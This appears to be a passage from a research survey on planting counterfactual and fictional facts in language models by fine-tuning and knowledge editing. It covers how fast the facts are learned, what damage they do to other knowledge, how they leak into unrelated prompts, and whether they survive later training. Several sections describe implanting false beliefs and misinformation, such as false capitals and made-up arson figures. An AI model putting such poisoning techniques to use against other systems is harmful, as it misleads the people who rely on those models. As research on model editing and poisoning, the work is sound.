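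Later work treats knowledge as a matter of degree instead of dividing facts into known and unknown. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tracked how a model learned facts about terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for describing patients' symptoms. For facts the model knew latently, meaning that it held them but did not reliably produce them, learning peaked in epoch 2 at 21.1% of the facts per epoch. For the other facts, learning peaked in epoch 4 at 9.7%, and the model was still acquiring some of them at epoch 20. At any given time, a fact with latent knowledge was about 2.6 times as likely to be the next one learned. Unknown real facts can therefore be a misleading control unless the experimenter also matches their starting probabilities.

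Learning speed also depends on how often the subject appears in the model's training data. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that models in continued pretraining learned updated facts about frequently mentioned entities within a few epochs and then lost them. They learned hardly anything about rare entities. In one run of 100 epochs, recall peaked between epochs 3 and 5 and then collapsed, although the model kept getting better at predicting the training documents. Time to held-out answers can therefore be misleading, since a model may pass the test at epoch 4 and fail it at epoch 20. The experimenter should test at regular intervals and report the whole curve.

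### Whether a real name makes a difference

If the familiarity of the subject matters this much, a real name might make a planted fact easier to learn even when nothing contradicts it. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) made the largest comparison of this kind in *From Style to Facts*, which investigates why fine-tuning teaches a model a tone of voice much more reliably than facts. In their opening demonstration, an evaluator matched fine-tuned responses to the intended tone 96.3% of the time, but models trained on Wikipedia articles about 2024 events correctly answered only 11% of questions about them.

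To find the cause, they fine-tuned nearly 700 versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 models and gave each one six kinds of test, for about 4,000 experiments. The planted facts concerned real entities, fictional counterparts to them, or a persona that the model was to adopt, such as a park ranger called Leif. The fictional referee Gotthard Dietrich, for instance, was a counterpart to Gottfried Dienst, who refereed the 1966 World Cup final. The facts came in mutually exclusive pairs, such as Dietrich having issued 317 or 305 yellow cards in his career, and the researchers picked one from each pair at random. Random selection is a good way to prevent the experimenter from choosing easier facts for one group than for another.

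Accuracy was much the same for real entities, fictional entities and personas, but other choices had larger effects. Questions and answers were much better training material than encyclopedia-style articles, numbers were harder to teach than categories, and accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000. If two groups of facts differ in any of these respects, that difference could easily make one group seem faster to learn.

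The result doesn't show how quickly models learn contradicting facts. Zhao and colleagues tested their main models after 100 epochs, when a fact learned in 10 epochs would look the same as one learned in 60. All the planted facts, including those about real entities, were invented so as not to contradict anything. The researchers took their real entities from short Wikipedia articles, reasoning that it is harder to invent facts about famous subjects without contradicting something. A model may have known little more about many of these entities than about the fictional ones. The personas also had only one training format, in which the model answered in character. For obscure subjects, then, a real name seems to give little advantage by the end of training, but Hendrix is a very different case.

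### Both kinds under one recipe

Few experiments compare how fast models learn counterfactual and fictional facts under the same training recipe. The clearest is in *Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026), which mainly studied whether the order of pretraining data affects how easily a model learns later changes. Zhao and Zhu trained small models from scratch on generated biographies. At the smallest scale, the biographies covered 25,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. The training data left out 1,000 of these people and included 1,000 records for each of the others.

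Zhao and Zhu then taught each model single facts. Some replaced an attribute of a person in the model's training data, and others gave an attribute to a person who wasn't in it. Both kinds used the same sentence templates and the same lists of possible answers, so the answers were equally familiar. These facts are much closer to the matched pairs an experimenter needs than the Darrieux and Myrthil sentences are. For each fact, they trained a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights, and counted the steps until the new answer overtook the model's previous top answer. The table gives the medians for models trained on the biographies in random order, without dates.

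| Parameters | Known person, fact replaced | Unseen person, fact added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | 88 steps | 59 steps | 1.5 |
| 350 million | 116 steps | 65 steps | 1.8 |
| 682 million | 118 steps | 63.5 steps | 1.9 |

Contradicting facts took longer to learn at every model size, and the ratio between the two learning times grew with model size. Contradicting facts also took longer under stricter tests. On a smaller sample from the 110-million-parameter model, the new answer took 89 steps to become the most probable of all possible answers for a known person and 57 for an unseen one. It took 99.5 and 71.5 steps, respectively, to reach a probability of 0.5.

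Step counts depend on the training setup, so an experimenter can compare ratios across studies with some confidence, but not raw counts. When Zhao and Zhu lowered the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, replacing a changeable attribute such as an employer took 781 steps instead of 32.5, and adding one took 492 instead of 20. The ratio between the two stayed at about 1.6. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, it was about 2.3, close to the doubling in epochs that Clemente and colleagues report.

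Zhao and Zhu also derived a formula for the number of steps that resembles the toy case:

steps ≈ D / (η · A · ‖g₀‖₁)

D is the initial gap in log-probability between the old answer and the new one, and η is the learning rate. ‖g₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the initial gradient across the trainable weights, and A is a constant fitted once. The predictions correlated with the observed counts at 0.91. The gradient term accounts for how strongly the model's scores respond to a change in its weights, which the toy case leaves out. The toy case, with its fixed scores, also wrongly predicts that the gap closes more slowly as training proceeds. In the 110-million-parameter model trained on shuffled biographies, the gap closed 1.8 times as fast on average as on the first step. The bounds of 2.0 and 1.4 units therefore don't hold for a real network, although the predicted order does.

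How the model learned the old fact mattered even more than whether the new one contradicted it. When Zhao and Zhu presented each person's records in chronological order during pretraining, the largest model needed only 49 steps to replace a fact about a known person, fewer than the 63.5 steps that the model trained on shuffled records needed to add a fact about an unknown person. The models trained in order had much larger initial gradients, so they closed even a wide gap quickly. Ordinary pretraining does not keep the documents about each person in date order, so the shuffled models are probably the better guide to most language models.

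This is good evidence that contradicting facts take longer to reach first place, but it comes from small models trained only on biographies. Zhao and Zhu did not measure how long the models took to learn to answer held-out questions, where a familiar subject might help most. Their known and unseen people also differ in familiarity, not only in whether the new fact conflicts with an old one. *MMKU-Bench* compared updates to known entities with new knowledge and found the updates easier to learn, so familiarity may sometimes outweigh the delay caused by contradiction. Adding a third group of people, who appear throughout the biographies but with one attribute always missing, would show how much of the difference comes from familiarity and how much from conflict.

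## Measuring damage to other knowledge

Contradicting facts usually need more training steps than new ones, and each step changes weights that the model also uses for other facts, so teaching contradicting facts may do more damage. After teaching a model that Hendrix and Haskett played the violin, the experimenter has to test what else the model now gets wrong, and whether the Hendrix claim did more harm than the Haskett claim.

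### Four places to look

An injection can change a model's answers in four places, and a test of one can easily miss the others.

| What may change | Example after the Hendrix injection | Sign of damage |
|---|---|---|
| The same subject's other facts | "Jimi Hendrix was born in" | Seattle loses probability |
| Facts about similar subjects | "The main instrument of Eric Clapton is the" | Guitar loses probability |
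| Unrelated facts | "The capital of Australia is" | Canberra loses probability |
| Prompts that have nothing to do with the claim but leave room for the new object | "For her birthday she asked for a" | Violin gains probability (*leakage*) |

Tests of the same subject should use facts that don't depend on the planted claim. If Hendrix was mainly a violinist, he probably wasn't famous for playing a Fender Stratocaster, so a change in that belief would be a reasonable consequence rather than damage. His birthplace is a better test because it is unrelated to his instrument. Haskett is harder to test because the model has no other facts about him to lose. One solution is to plant the same trivial detail about both men beforehand, such as the name of a childhood dog, and check whether the model still recalls it after the violin claim is planted.

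CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts test similar subjects using people like Clapton, but the subjects most similar to Haskett are other invented people. If the model has learned that unfamiliar musicians play the violin, the average probability of "violin" over the fifty invented names will rise from 0.07, and prompts about Clapton will not reveal the change.

Unrelated facts should come from relations that the injection doesn't involve, and the model should get them right by a clear margin beforehand. For each fact in the first three rows,

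damage = ln p_before(correct answer) − ln p_after(correct answer)

and for each prompt in the last row,

leakage = ln p_after(new object) − ln p_before(new object)

If the model's answer for Clapton's instrument changes from guitar to violin, the change shows both damage and leakage. Recording which answer replaced the correct one is therefore useful. Accuracy alone can't distinguish a fact the model has lost from one it still stores but now ranks below the new object.

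### Ten contradictions and 2,000 old facts

Clemente and colleagues report a very large difference in damage between contradicting and non-contradicting updates. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on 2,000 "old" facts, taught each model up to 1,000 more, and then tested the old ones again. The additional facts conflicted with nothing in one condition, and in the other they contradicted facts the model had learned earlier in the experiment, though not the 2,000 old ones. Most of the detailed results are averages over five runs with GPT-2 small, each with a different selection of facts.

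They also tried limiting which neurons could change, on the theory that changing little-used neurons would do less harm. While the model learned the old facts, they added up the size of each neuron's gradients. They called the neurons with the lowest totals "plastic" and those with the highest "stubborn".

Learning contradicting facts damaged GPT-2 small's knowledge of old facts far more than learning non-conflicting ones. After 1,000 non-conflicting facts, ordinary fine-tuning left the model with about 93% accuracy on the old facts. Updating only plastic neurons kept accuracy above 98%, but learning the new facts then required changing more neurons.

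| Contradictions taught | Ordinary fine-tuning: old facts kept | Contradictions learned | 8,000 plastic neurons: old facts kept | Contradictions learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 90.9% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 99.8% | 43.3% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 18.2% | 99.1% | 21.8% | 28.3% |

Clemente and colleagues summarise this as accuracy falling below 60% after only 10 to 100 contradictions. That figure matches one of their gentler methods, which updated the 8,000 neurons with the largest gradients on the new facts and kept 59.6% of the old facts after ten contradictions. Ordinary fine-tuning kept far fewer. Updating plastic neurons preserved the old facts after ten contradictions, but the model learned almost none of the ten. With 1,000 contradictions, the model lost most of the old facts and still learned under a third of the new answers.

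The larger models showed the same contrast. GPT-2 XL lost many old facts after contradictory updates, even in runs where it failed to learn the contradictions, but retained them well after non-conflicting updates. Clemente and colleagues caution that the 2,000 tracked facts are a small part of the model's knowledge, so the non-conflicting updates may have damaged facts that they didn't track.

The strangest figure in the table is the 10.7%, because with ordinary fine-tuning, ten contradictions did more damage than a hundred or a thousand. If contradiction itself were the cause, more contradictions should do more harm. The training procedure may be the cause instead. Clemente and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ for GPT-2 small, fifty times the highest rate they list in their search for GPT-2 XL settings. Training a small model repeatedly on ten sentences at that rate might badly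 damage it regardless of their content. Teaching the model ten non-conflicting facts in the same way would test this, but the experiment did not include that condition.

### What else differed between the conditions

The non-conflicting facts probably came from CounterFact, because Clemente and colleagues made only about 1,000 invented facts, too few to supply a different 1,000 for each of five runs. GPT-2 may have already partly learned some of the CounterFact statements, so this condition provides little evidence about the damage from invented facts.

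The contradicting condition also had an extra stage of training. Its models learned the 2,000 old facts, then 1,000 new facts, then 1,000 contradictions of the new facts, while the non-conflicting condition stopped after the second stage. The extra stage probably doesn't explain much of the gap, since a stage of 1,000 non-conflicting facts lowered accuracy by only about 7 percentage points, and accuracy in the contradicting condition fell to 18%. Still, a third stage of non-conflicting facts would have been an easy control to add.

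A bigger problem is that the model had only just learned the old facts, which came from the same dataset as the contradictions, so the two sets presumably share relations and sentence patterns. A model that has quickly memorised 3,000 such sentences and then has to change its answers to 1,000 of them may learn to change its answers to the rest too. This would be an extreme case of the common shift that *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* describes, and weak evidence about whether teaching the model that Hendrix played the violin damages what it learned about Australia in pretraining. Clemente and colleagues had already extracted 600 facts that GPT-2 small knew from pretraining, and tracking those would have been more informative.

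The amount of training also differed, since full fine-tuning on contradictions ran for twice as many epochs. But Clemente and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters with identical settings in both conditions. The models trained on contradictions learned their new facts less well than those trained on non-conflicting facts, but still lost many more of the old ones. This is the paper's best evidence that the content of the updates matters, not just the amount of training. It supports the claim that contradicting recently taught facts is very destructive to other recently taught facts. Whether counterfactual facts do more damage than fictional ones remains open.

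### New facts do damage too

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found in *How do language models learn facts?* that entirely new facts damaged a model's other knowledge, even though they contradicted nothing in the training data. They trained a small model, with 44 million parameters outside its embeddings, on biographies of 64,000 made-up people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They then fine-tuned the model on people who were not in the original biographies.

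The model's performance on the original 64,000 people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing the old biographies back into the training data (*replay*) helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. The loss figures somewhat exaggerate the damage, because even at the worst point, when the loss was close to that of a model that knew nothing about individuals, the model still got some of their attributes right.

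Fine-tuning on people from the original training data caused no such collapse. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared much more often than the rest. Its accuracy on the rarer people was about 50%. Further training on them raised it to nearly 70% without the rapid loss that training on new people caused. This could help explain the mild damage in Clemente and colleagues' non-conflicting condition, if GPT-2 had already learned something about the subjects.

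Zucchet and colleagues explain the collapse partly by the model's overconfidence. Once it had learned about individuals, it also made confident wrong guesses about people it had never seen, so adding facts about a new person also meant overwriting wrong answers. An experimenter can check for this by looking at the strongest rival answer for each invented subject. For Haskett, that answer scored only 0.24.

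The model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, hardly changed during fine-tuning. A much simpler network with no attention was then trained to match 8,192 random keys to 30 possible values. When it was taught new pairs, the old ones were damaged in much the same way. These results suggest that new entries corrupt old ones in the feed-forward layers, which work roughly like a lookup table. ROME edits these layers too. The experiment did not test contradicting facts, and a small model filled with near-identical biographies may be unusually fragile.

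Unknown real facts do similar harm in a larger model. Gekhman and colleagues had already seen PaLM 2 lose known facts while learning unknown ones. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter without Harming LLM?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct facts it had always gotten wrong, varying the number from 1 to 3,000. They then tested it on 21,036 questions, of which it had answered 2,732 correctly every time before training.

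Learning a single unknown fact made the model fail completely on 5 of those 2,732 questions. Learning ten made it fail completely on 409, or 15%. The number then fell to 392 with 50 facts and 314 with 100. The contradiction experiment showed the same odd pattern, with the smallest set of more than one fact doing the most damage, but the facts in this experiment weren't meant to contradict anything.

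After learning ten facts, the model also began to repeat itself. The number of distinct answers across all the test runs fell from 48,136 to 22,804, and the model answered with the French town Alençon thousands of times. The original model had declined to answer 15% of the questions, but the retrained one always answered. A test that counts only wrong answers would miss that change if it left out questions the original model couldn't answer.

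Whether the remedy that Pletenev and colleagues tried reduced the damage depends on the measure. When they added one known fact for each of the ten unknown ones, the overall rate at which knowledge got worse fell from 0.245 to 0.181. Partial losses became rarer, but the number of questions that went from always right to never right rose from 409 to 709.

### Distance between the old answer and the new one

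The damage from a contradiction may depend on how different the new object is from the old one. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism for this in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*. Models often store related things in an orderly arrangement, and an edit disturbs more of that arrangement the further it moves something. In Llama 3.1, for example, the internal vectors for the twelve months form a ring. An edit that puts the wrong month after January has to pull part of the ring out of place, which can corrupt other facts that depend on the ring.

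To test this, they trained a two-layer model on an artificial world of 2,048 entities. Each entity had a place in three unrelated circular orders, and each fact linked an entity to a neighbour up to four places away in one of them. The trained model's internal vectors also formed rings. They then used ROME to change one fact at a time, choosing a new object one to four places from the old one.

The three circles make a neat damage test. The edited fact belonged to one circle, the editing method used facts from the second to limit side effects, and the third served only for testing. Nishi and colleagues measured distortion by comparing D, the table of distances between every pair of entity vectors, before and after the edit:

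R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

where ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. These are the average results for the second circle, which the editing method was supposed to protect.

| Places between old and new object | Distortion score | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 20.8 | 67 |
| 3 | 25.3 | 75 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 75 |

Edits that corrected the model's mistakes also lowered accuracy by about 22 points, so an edit can do harm without planting a falsehood. Across those corrections, the distortion score accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy.

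A similar test used MEMIT to make 36 edits about the months in Llama 3 8B Instruct, in batches of four. Each edit shifted a correct answer, such as September for the month eight months after January, by one, two or three months. Larger shifts distorted the model's ring-shaped representation of the months more and lowered its score further on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

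This is good evidence for an effect of distance, because the researchers chose the distance themselves. But they studied knowledge editing, which changes only one or a few weight matrices, and ordinary training may make smaller changes across more weights. The theory also provides no way to measure distance for a fictional fact, which has no old object, though distance from the model's top prediction might work. For counterfactual facts, researchers should choose the new object carefully. The rule in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, which picks the objects to which the model assigns the lowest probability, may also pick distant ones and so make contradictions look more harmful than they usually are.

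### Leakage into unrelated prompts

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied leakage, which they call "priming", in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to produce 1,320 short texts, each built around one of twelve keywords for colours, places, jobs and foods. The texts included true statements, fantastical stories, outright falsehoods and randomly scrambled words. The researchers trained a model on one text at a time, over 20 to 40 consecutive batches, and then prompted it on the same theme. After training on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, PaLM 2 began describing sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

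Their leakage score is the average, over the test prompts, of

p_after(keyword) / p_before(keyword)

Of the eight properties measured before training, the keyword's probability in the text best predicted leakage. Keywords that the model gave a probability below about 0.001 tended to leak, while those above that threshold leaked very little. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Three presentations of a text, spaced twenty batches apart, were enough to produce it. Prompts on other themes showed much less leakage.

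In the violin example, the new object starts at a probability of 0.01 for Hendrix and 0.06 for Haskett. Both are well above the threshold, so neither claim should leak much if the threshold applies to such short statements. A contradiction of something the model is very sure of could easily start below 0.001, but so could a bizarre fictional fact. A researcher who compares firmly held counterfactual facts with ordinary fictional ones may find more leakage from the contradictions only because they are more surprising. Using the same new object and test prompts for both also makes p_before identical, so the scores are easy to compare.

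It's unclear why surprising words leak. A surprising word needs a larger rise in probability, which might spill over into other prompts. Leakage increased along with memorisation during the first five training steps in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

The first of two remedies that Sun and colleagues found is to rewrite the text so that the keyword is less surprising. For example, a text stating that ripe bananas are vermilion would first call them a bright red-orange and then name the shade. This reduced leakage by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. But the score counts only the keyword, so it would miss leakage of "red-orange".

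The second remedy discards the largest 8% of the weight changes after training. This reduced leakage by a median of 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama, again with little effect on memorisation. Surprisingly, this works, and the researchers don't know why. Either remedy would spoil a comparison between counterfactual and fictional facts if the experimenter applied it to only one kind.

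### True and false statements inside the model

Planting falsehoods could also weaken a model's general ability to tell true from false. One test used synthetic document fine-tuning on two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. A probe used each model's internal activity to score 40 plainly true or false statements. In the 8-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning, true statements scored 0.90 on average and false ones 0.02, a gap of 0.88.

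| Training documents for the 8-billion-parameter model | Number | Probe's score for the planted claim before training | Gap between true and false afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 40,000 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| A newly discovered dwarf planet | 60,000 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Arithmetic that gives different results in different places | 80,000 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The gap shrank in the smaller model too, from 0.86 to between 0.76 and 0.79. Fitting a new probe after training didn't remove the effect. The evidence that false claims caused it is mixed. Training on two sets of ordinary dialogue left the larger model's gap almost unchanged, but training on a set of mathematical reasoning with no planted falsehoods reduced it to 0.75.

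The table also gives little evidence that contradiction caused the damage. The probe already rated the dwarf planet claim as probably true, so it was closer to a fictional fact than a counterfactual one. Yet it narrowed the gap more than the cake instructions, which the probe had rated as almost certainly false. In the larger model, the damage instead increased with the number of documents. Three claims are too few to establish a trend, but any conclusion about the effect of falsehood would first require comparing claims with equal numbers of documents.

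### Controls for a fair comparison

The experimenter's choice of when to stop training can determine the result. Suppose the Hendrix and Haskett injections produce these made-up measurements.

| Training steps | Probability of violin, Hendrix | Damage, Hendrix | Probability of violin, Haskett | Damage, Haskett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 90 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

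Training on either claim does the same damage after the same number of steps. But the contradicting Hendrix claim takes 90 steps to reach a probability of 0.50, while the invented Haskett claim takes 60, so teaching the contradiction to that level does 50% more damage. Experimenters should therefore plot damage against steps, to show the damage per step, and against the new answer's probability (or equivalently its loss), to show the total damage from teaching the fact.

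A third comparison holds the size of the weight change equal. This size, written ‖ΔW‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. Suppose ‖ΔW‖ is 3 for Hendrix and 2 for Haskett. The experimenter can multiply the Hendrix changes by 2/3, add them to the original weights and measure the damage again. If the Hendrix changes still do more damage, the extra damage comes from which weights changed and in what direction. If the difference disappears, contradictions may do more damage only because they require a larger change. Scaling also weakens the new fact, so this test can't replace the comparison at equal learning.

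Tests of both kinds of fact also need a baseline, because any further training can do some damage. The baseline should be a copy of the model trained for the same number of steps, in the same format, on facts it already gets right. The damage in that copy is the amount that training causes without new or contradicting content.

These controls would make Clemente and colleagues' experiment much more informative without changing its basic design. The researchers could teach a single model the 2,000 old facts and the 1,000 facts that will later be contradicted, then make three copies of it. The first copy would learn contradictions, the second would learn matched facts about invented people, and the third would repeat facts it already knew. The researchers would run each condition with 10, 100 and 1,000 facts, using the same learning rate and batch size. They would then test all the copies on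 the recently taught facts and, separately, on the 600 facts that GPT-2 small had learned in pretraining.

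## Testing whether planted facts survive further training

Once the model answers "violin" for both Hendrix and Haskett, the experimenter can train it further on text that mentions neither fact and see how long the answers last. The experimenter records the probabilities of the new object, the old object and the other candidates at regular intervals. Interpreting the results is harder than running the test, because an answer can disappear in more than one way and for more than one reason.

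### What can happen to the answer

Here are some made-up probabilities for Hendrix's main instrument.

| | Violin | Guitar | Piano | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before injection | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.05 | |
| Just after injection | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Later, if the fact survives | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Later, after reversion | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Later, after drift | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

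The last column gives retention in log-probabilities. It is the same for reversion and drift, even though the top answer is "guitar" in one case and "piano" in the other, so an experimenter who tracks only the new object can't tell them apart. A retention of 0.46 also overstates how much of the planted fact survives, because the model no longer answers "violin" in either case and has kept only 8% of the gain in plain probability. It's best to report retention in both log-probabilities and plain probabilities, along with the top answer.

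If "guitar" overtakes "violin" for Haskett, the model has gone back to predicting what is likely for musicians in general. To compare the results for the two men, the experimenter can count a planted fact as lost whenever "violin" is no longer the top answer, and separately record which answer replaced it for Hendrix.

### Text that omits the fact and text that corrects it

The planted answer may fade while the model trains on text about other things (*passive loss*), or the later text may state the old answer again (*re-teaching*). Ordinary text often states that Hendrix played the guitar but never mentions Haskett, so a counterfactual fact could look less durable than a fictional one only because the later text keeps correcting it.

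Separating the two requires two further training runs from the same injected model, with the same number of steps, one with the correct statements and one without them. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, did this with capital cities. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Each of eleven countries had 1,000 false statements, alongside 465 true ones. They then trained the model for 2,048 more updates, either on geography statements that left out those countries or on their true capitals.

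Further training without the true statements caused no loss of the planted facts. Across three runs, the number of prompts that the model completed with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. In a separate comparison of the two candidate answers, the model ranked the true capital above the false city in 14 of 165 cases after the run without corrections and in 163 after the run with them. The reversion therefore came almost entirely from re-teaching the true capitals.

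However, the false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens, and a fact that the model has seen only ten times may well fade by itself. Tian and Rizoiu also did not test fictional facts, so we don't know how quickly those would have faded under the same treatment.

Smaller tests with one Llama model and one Gemma model gave a similar result. After training on fresh background text, the Llama model still gave the false capital for 11 of 12 facts, and the Gemma model did for all 12. Correction restored all 12 true capitals in both models, and the false answers did not return during another 512,000 tokens of training on text that didn't mention the countries.

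A model that returns to the true answers can still differ from one that never learned the false ones. In another version of the experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced the true statements with false ones instead of adding false ones beside them. Corrective training again restored the true answers in at least 96.4% of comparisons. They also tested the model with a guessing game, in which it answers yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital is among four named cities. A fixed rule then uses the answers to choose one of eight cards. The corrected model's answers led to the right card 10.8% of the time, slightly below chance. A model that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same corrective training.

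The injected models had scored above 80% in this game before the correction, so the harm came from the falsehood and its correction together. This result comes from three runs of one small model, but it is a good reason to test more than the restored answer.

Real text rarely corrects a planted fact every time or omits it entirely. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) mixed true and false versions of the same facts in different proportions during continued pretraining. When 50% to 100% of the versions were false, more than 55% of the model's responses changed from the true answer to the false one. The changes were abrupt, so an experimenter who tests the model only at the end of training could mistake a sudden switch for a gradual decline.

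### Choosing the later text

Texts that never mention a planted fact can still differ in how much they disturb it. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points once the model started to learn new facts. When the researchers removed the new facts from the training data, accuracy stayed level. Fine-tuning on a task that teaches no facts may therefore be too weak a test of whether a planted fact survives, and two studies that both used "unrelated" text may not have been equally demanding tests.

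If an answer disappears and then returns, that does not prove the model was taught it again either. In the experiments in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, recall of old facts collapsed when the model began learning new ones, then recovered as training on the same new facts continued. The old facts never appeared in the later text, so the model must have kept them stored throughout. If "guitar" comes back for Hendrix in the run without corrections, the model may likewise have kept that fact stored while failing to recall it.

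A copy of the model without the planted facts should go through the same later training, because its answers may change too. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested 183 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had actually charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. When asked how many people had been charged, the models answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies partway through training but in 3 of 48 at the end. By then, 15 of the 22 replies had changed to 133.

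This looks like drift, since 133 is neither the planted number nor the true one. But models trained on neutral text, without the posts, also often gave 133, so further training on such text may be enough to produce that answer in this model. If the model also answered 133 before injection, it reverted to its original answer.

An experimenter can also study contradiction without re-teaching by planting an invented fact and then overwriting it. For example, the experimenter first teaches the model that Haskett's main instrument is the guitar, then teaches it that the instrument is the violin. Ordinary documents will not restate the guitar claim. If the model reverts to the guitar more often for Hendrix than for Haskett after further training on ordinary text, but equally often for both after training on text that mentions neither man, re-teaching is probably responsible.

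*The Future of Facts* (2026) tested an overwrite of this kind. Partway through training on synthetic facts, the researchers changed the answer in every paraphrase of a fact. The model stopped producing the old answer, but when asked to verify statements, it confirmed both the old answer and the new one. An experimenter should therefore add a yes-or-no question about the old object, because the model may accept "guitar" long before it starts producing it again.

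### Edited facts and natural facts under the same training

Wen and Zhang compared how well their 50 edited facts and the 100 matched natural facts survived further training. They used four methods to edit GPT-2 XL. ROME and ordinary fine-tuning each changed a single layer, MEMIT made ten edits at a time across several layers, and MALMEN used a separate network trained to turn fine-tuning gradients into weight changes. They continued editing until the model gave the new answer for every edited fact.

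They then trained the edited models in four ways:

| Later training | Material | Training stopped at |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 60,000 texts from Common Crawl | A set loss on the texts |
| True facts | 3,000 CounterFact facts that the model had got wrong | 70% accuracy |
| Classification | 25,000 film reviews to label as positive or negative | 95% accuracy |
| Instruction-following | 10,000 questions and answers | A set loss on the answers |

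Wen and Zhang measured the share of facts the model still answered correctly, ignoring filler words such as "the". Editing lowered this share for natural facts from 100% to around 80%, and it stayed there through all four kinds of later training. In most cases, fewer of the edited facts survived. ROME and MEMIT edits survived worst after training on web text, classification and instruction-following, but ROME edits survived best when the later training consisted of short true facts. MALMEN edits lasted about as well as natural facts except after training on short true facts. Results were similar for Llama3-8B, though it was tested only with instruction-following training.

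The natural answers survived further training better than the edited ones, even though the edited answers had a far higher average probability just after editing, above 99%. Wen and Zhang suggest that a model learns a natural fact from many differently worded documents and stores it across many layers, whereas an edit relies on one wording and a few layers.

Their freezing experiments fit this. When later training changed only the layers after the 40th of GPT-2 XL's 48, edited facts survived as well as natural ones. Training only a window of five layers damaged edited facts most when the window was centred on the edited layer, but its position made little difference to natural facts.

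To try to rule out re-teaching, Wen and Zhang removed every text containing a significant word from the prompts or the true answers, and they applied the same filter to the natural facts. The losses are therefore probably passive. But every edited fact was a contradiction, so we can't tell from the comparison whether contradiction made the edits fragile or whether ROME would also have produced a fragile memory of Haskett. They could have settled this by also editing in some fictional facts.

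### From Apple to Intel

Wen and Zhang used ROME to change the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, then trained the model on the filtered web text. The model's three most probable next tokens at each stage, listed below, show what replaced the lost edit.

| Stage | Most probable | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Microsoft (0.258) | Nokia (0.201) | the (0.107) |
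| After the edit | Apple (0.992) | Nokia (0.004) | Google (0.001) |
| 0.4 epochs later | Apple (0.297) | Intel (0.179) | Nokia (0.004) |
| 0.8 epochs | Intel (0.183) | Apple (0.126) | IBM (0.056) |
| 1.2 epochs | Intel (0.170) | Nokia (0.051) | Apple (0.049) |
| 1.6 epochs | Intel (0.254) | Nokia (0.210) | Google (0.106) |
| 2 epochs | Intel (0.247) | Nokia (0.147) | Google (0.08) |

Apple lost most of its probability within 0.4 epochs and was no longer the top answer by 0.8 epochs. Microsoft, whose probability the edit had pushed below 0.001, never returned to the top three. This is drift, though Intel is still a technology company, so it is a sensible kind of answer.

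How much of this edit the model retains depends a lot on whether we measure probability or log-probability. The table doesn't give Apple's probability before the edit, but suppose it was 0.01. At 1.2 epochs, when Apple's probability was 0.049, the model would have kept 4% of the gain in probability and 35% of the gain in log-probability.

The same thing happened on average across all 50 edits. The planted answer quickly became less likely and related words quickly became more likely, then both levelled off. The true answer stayed unlikely. Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME is good at erasing the previous knowledge.

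*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) reports that a learned prompt signal recovered the pre-edit answer for about 80% of held-out edited facts, without changing the edited model's weights. The old answer can therefore remain in the model even when an ordinary prompt doesn't produce it, so "erasing" is probably too strong a word for what editing does.

The filter may also have made reversion less likely. It removed every text that mentioned Microsoft, so Microsoft was never a correct next token in training, while Intel and Nokia still could be. Training lowers the probability of words that the model predicts but that don't appear in the text. Natural facts survived the same filtering, so the effect can't be large for well-established answers, but it might matter more for an answer whose probability an edit has pushed below 0.001. A better filter would remove only statements about who made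 Windows Mobile.

### Editing methods across 254 configurations

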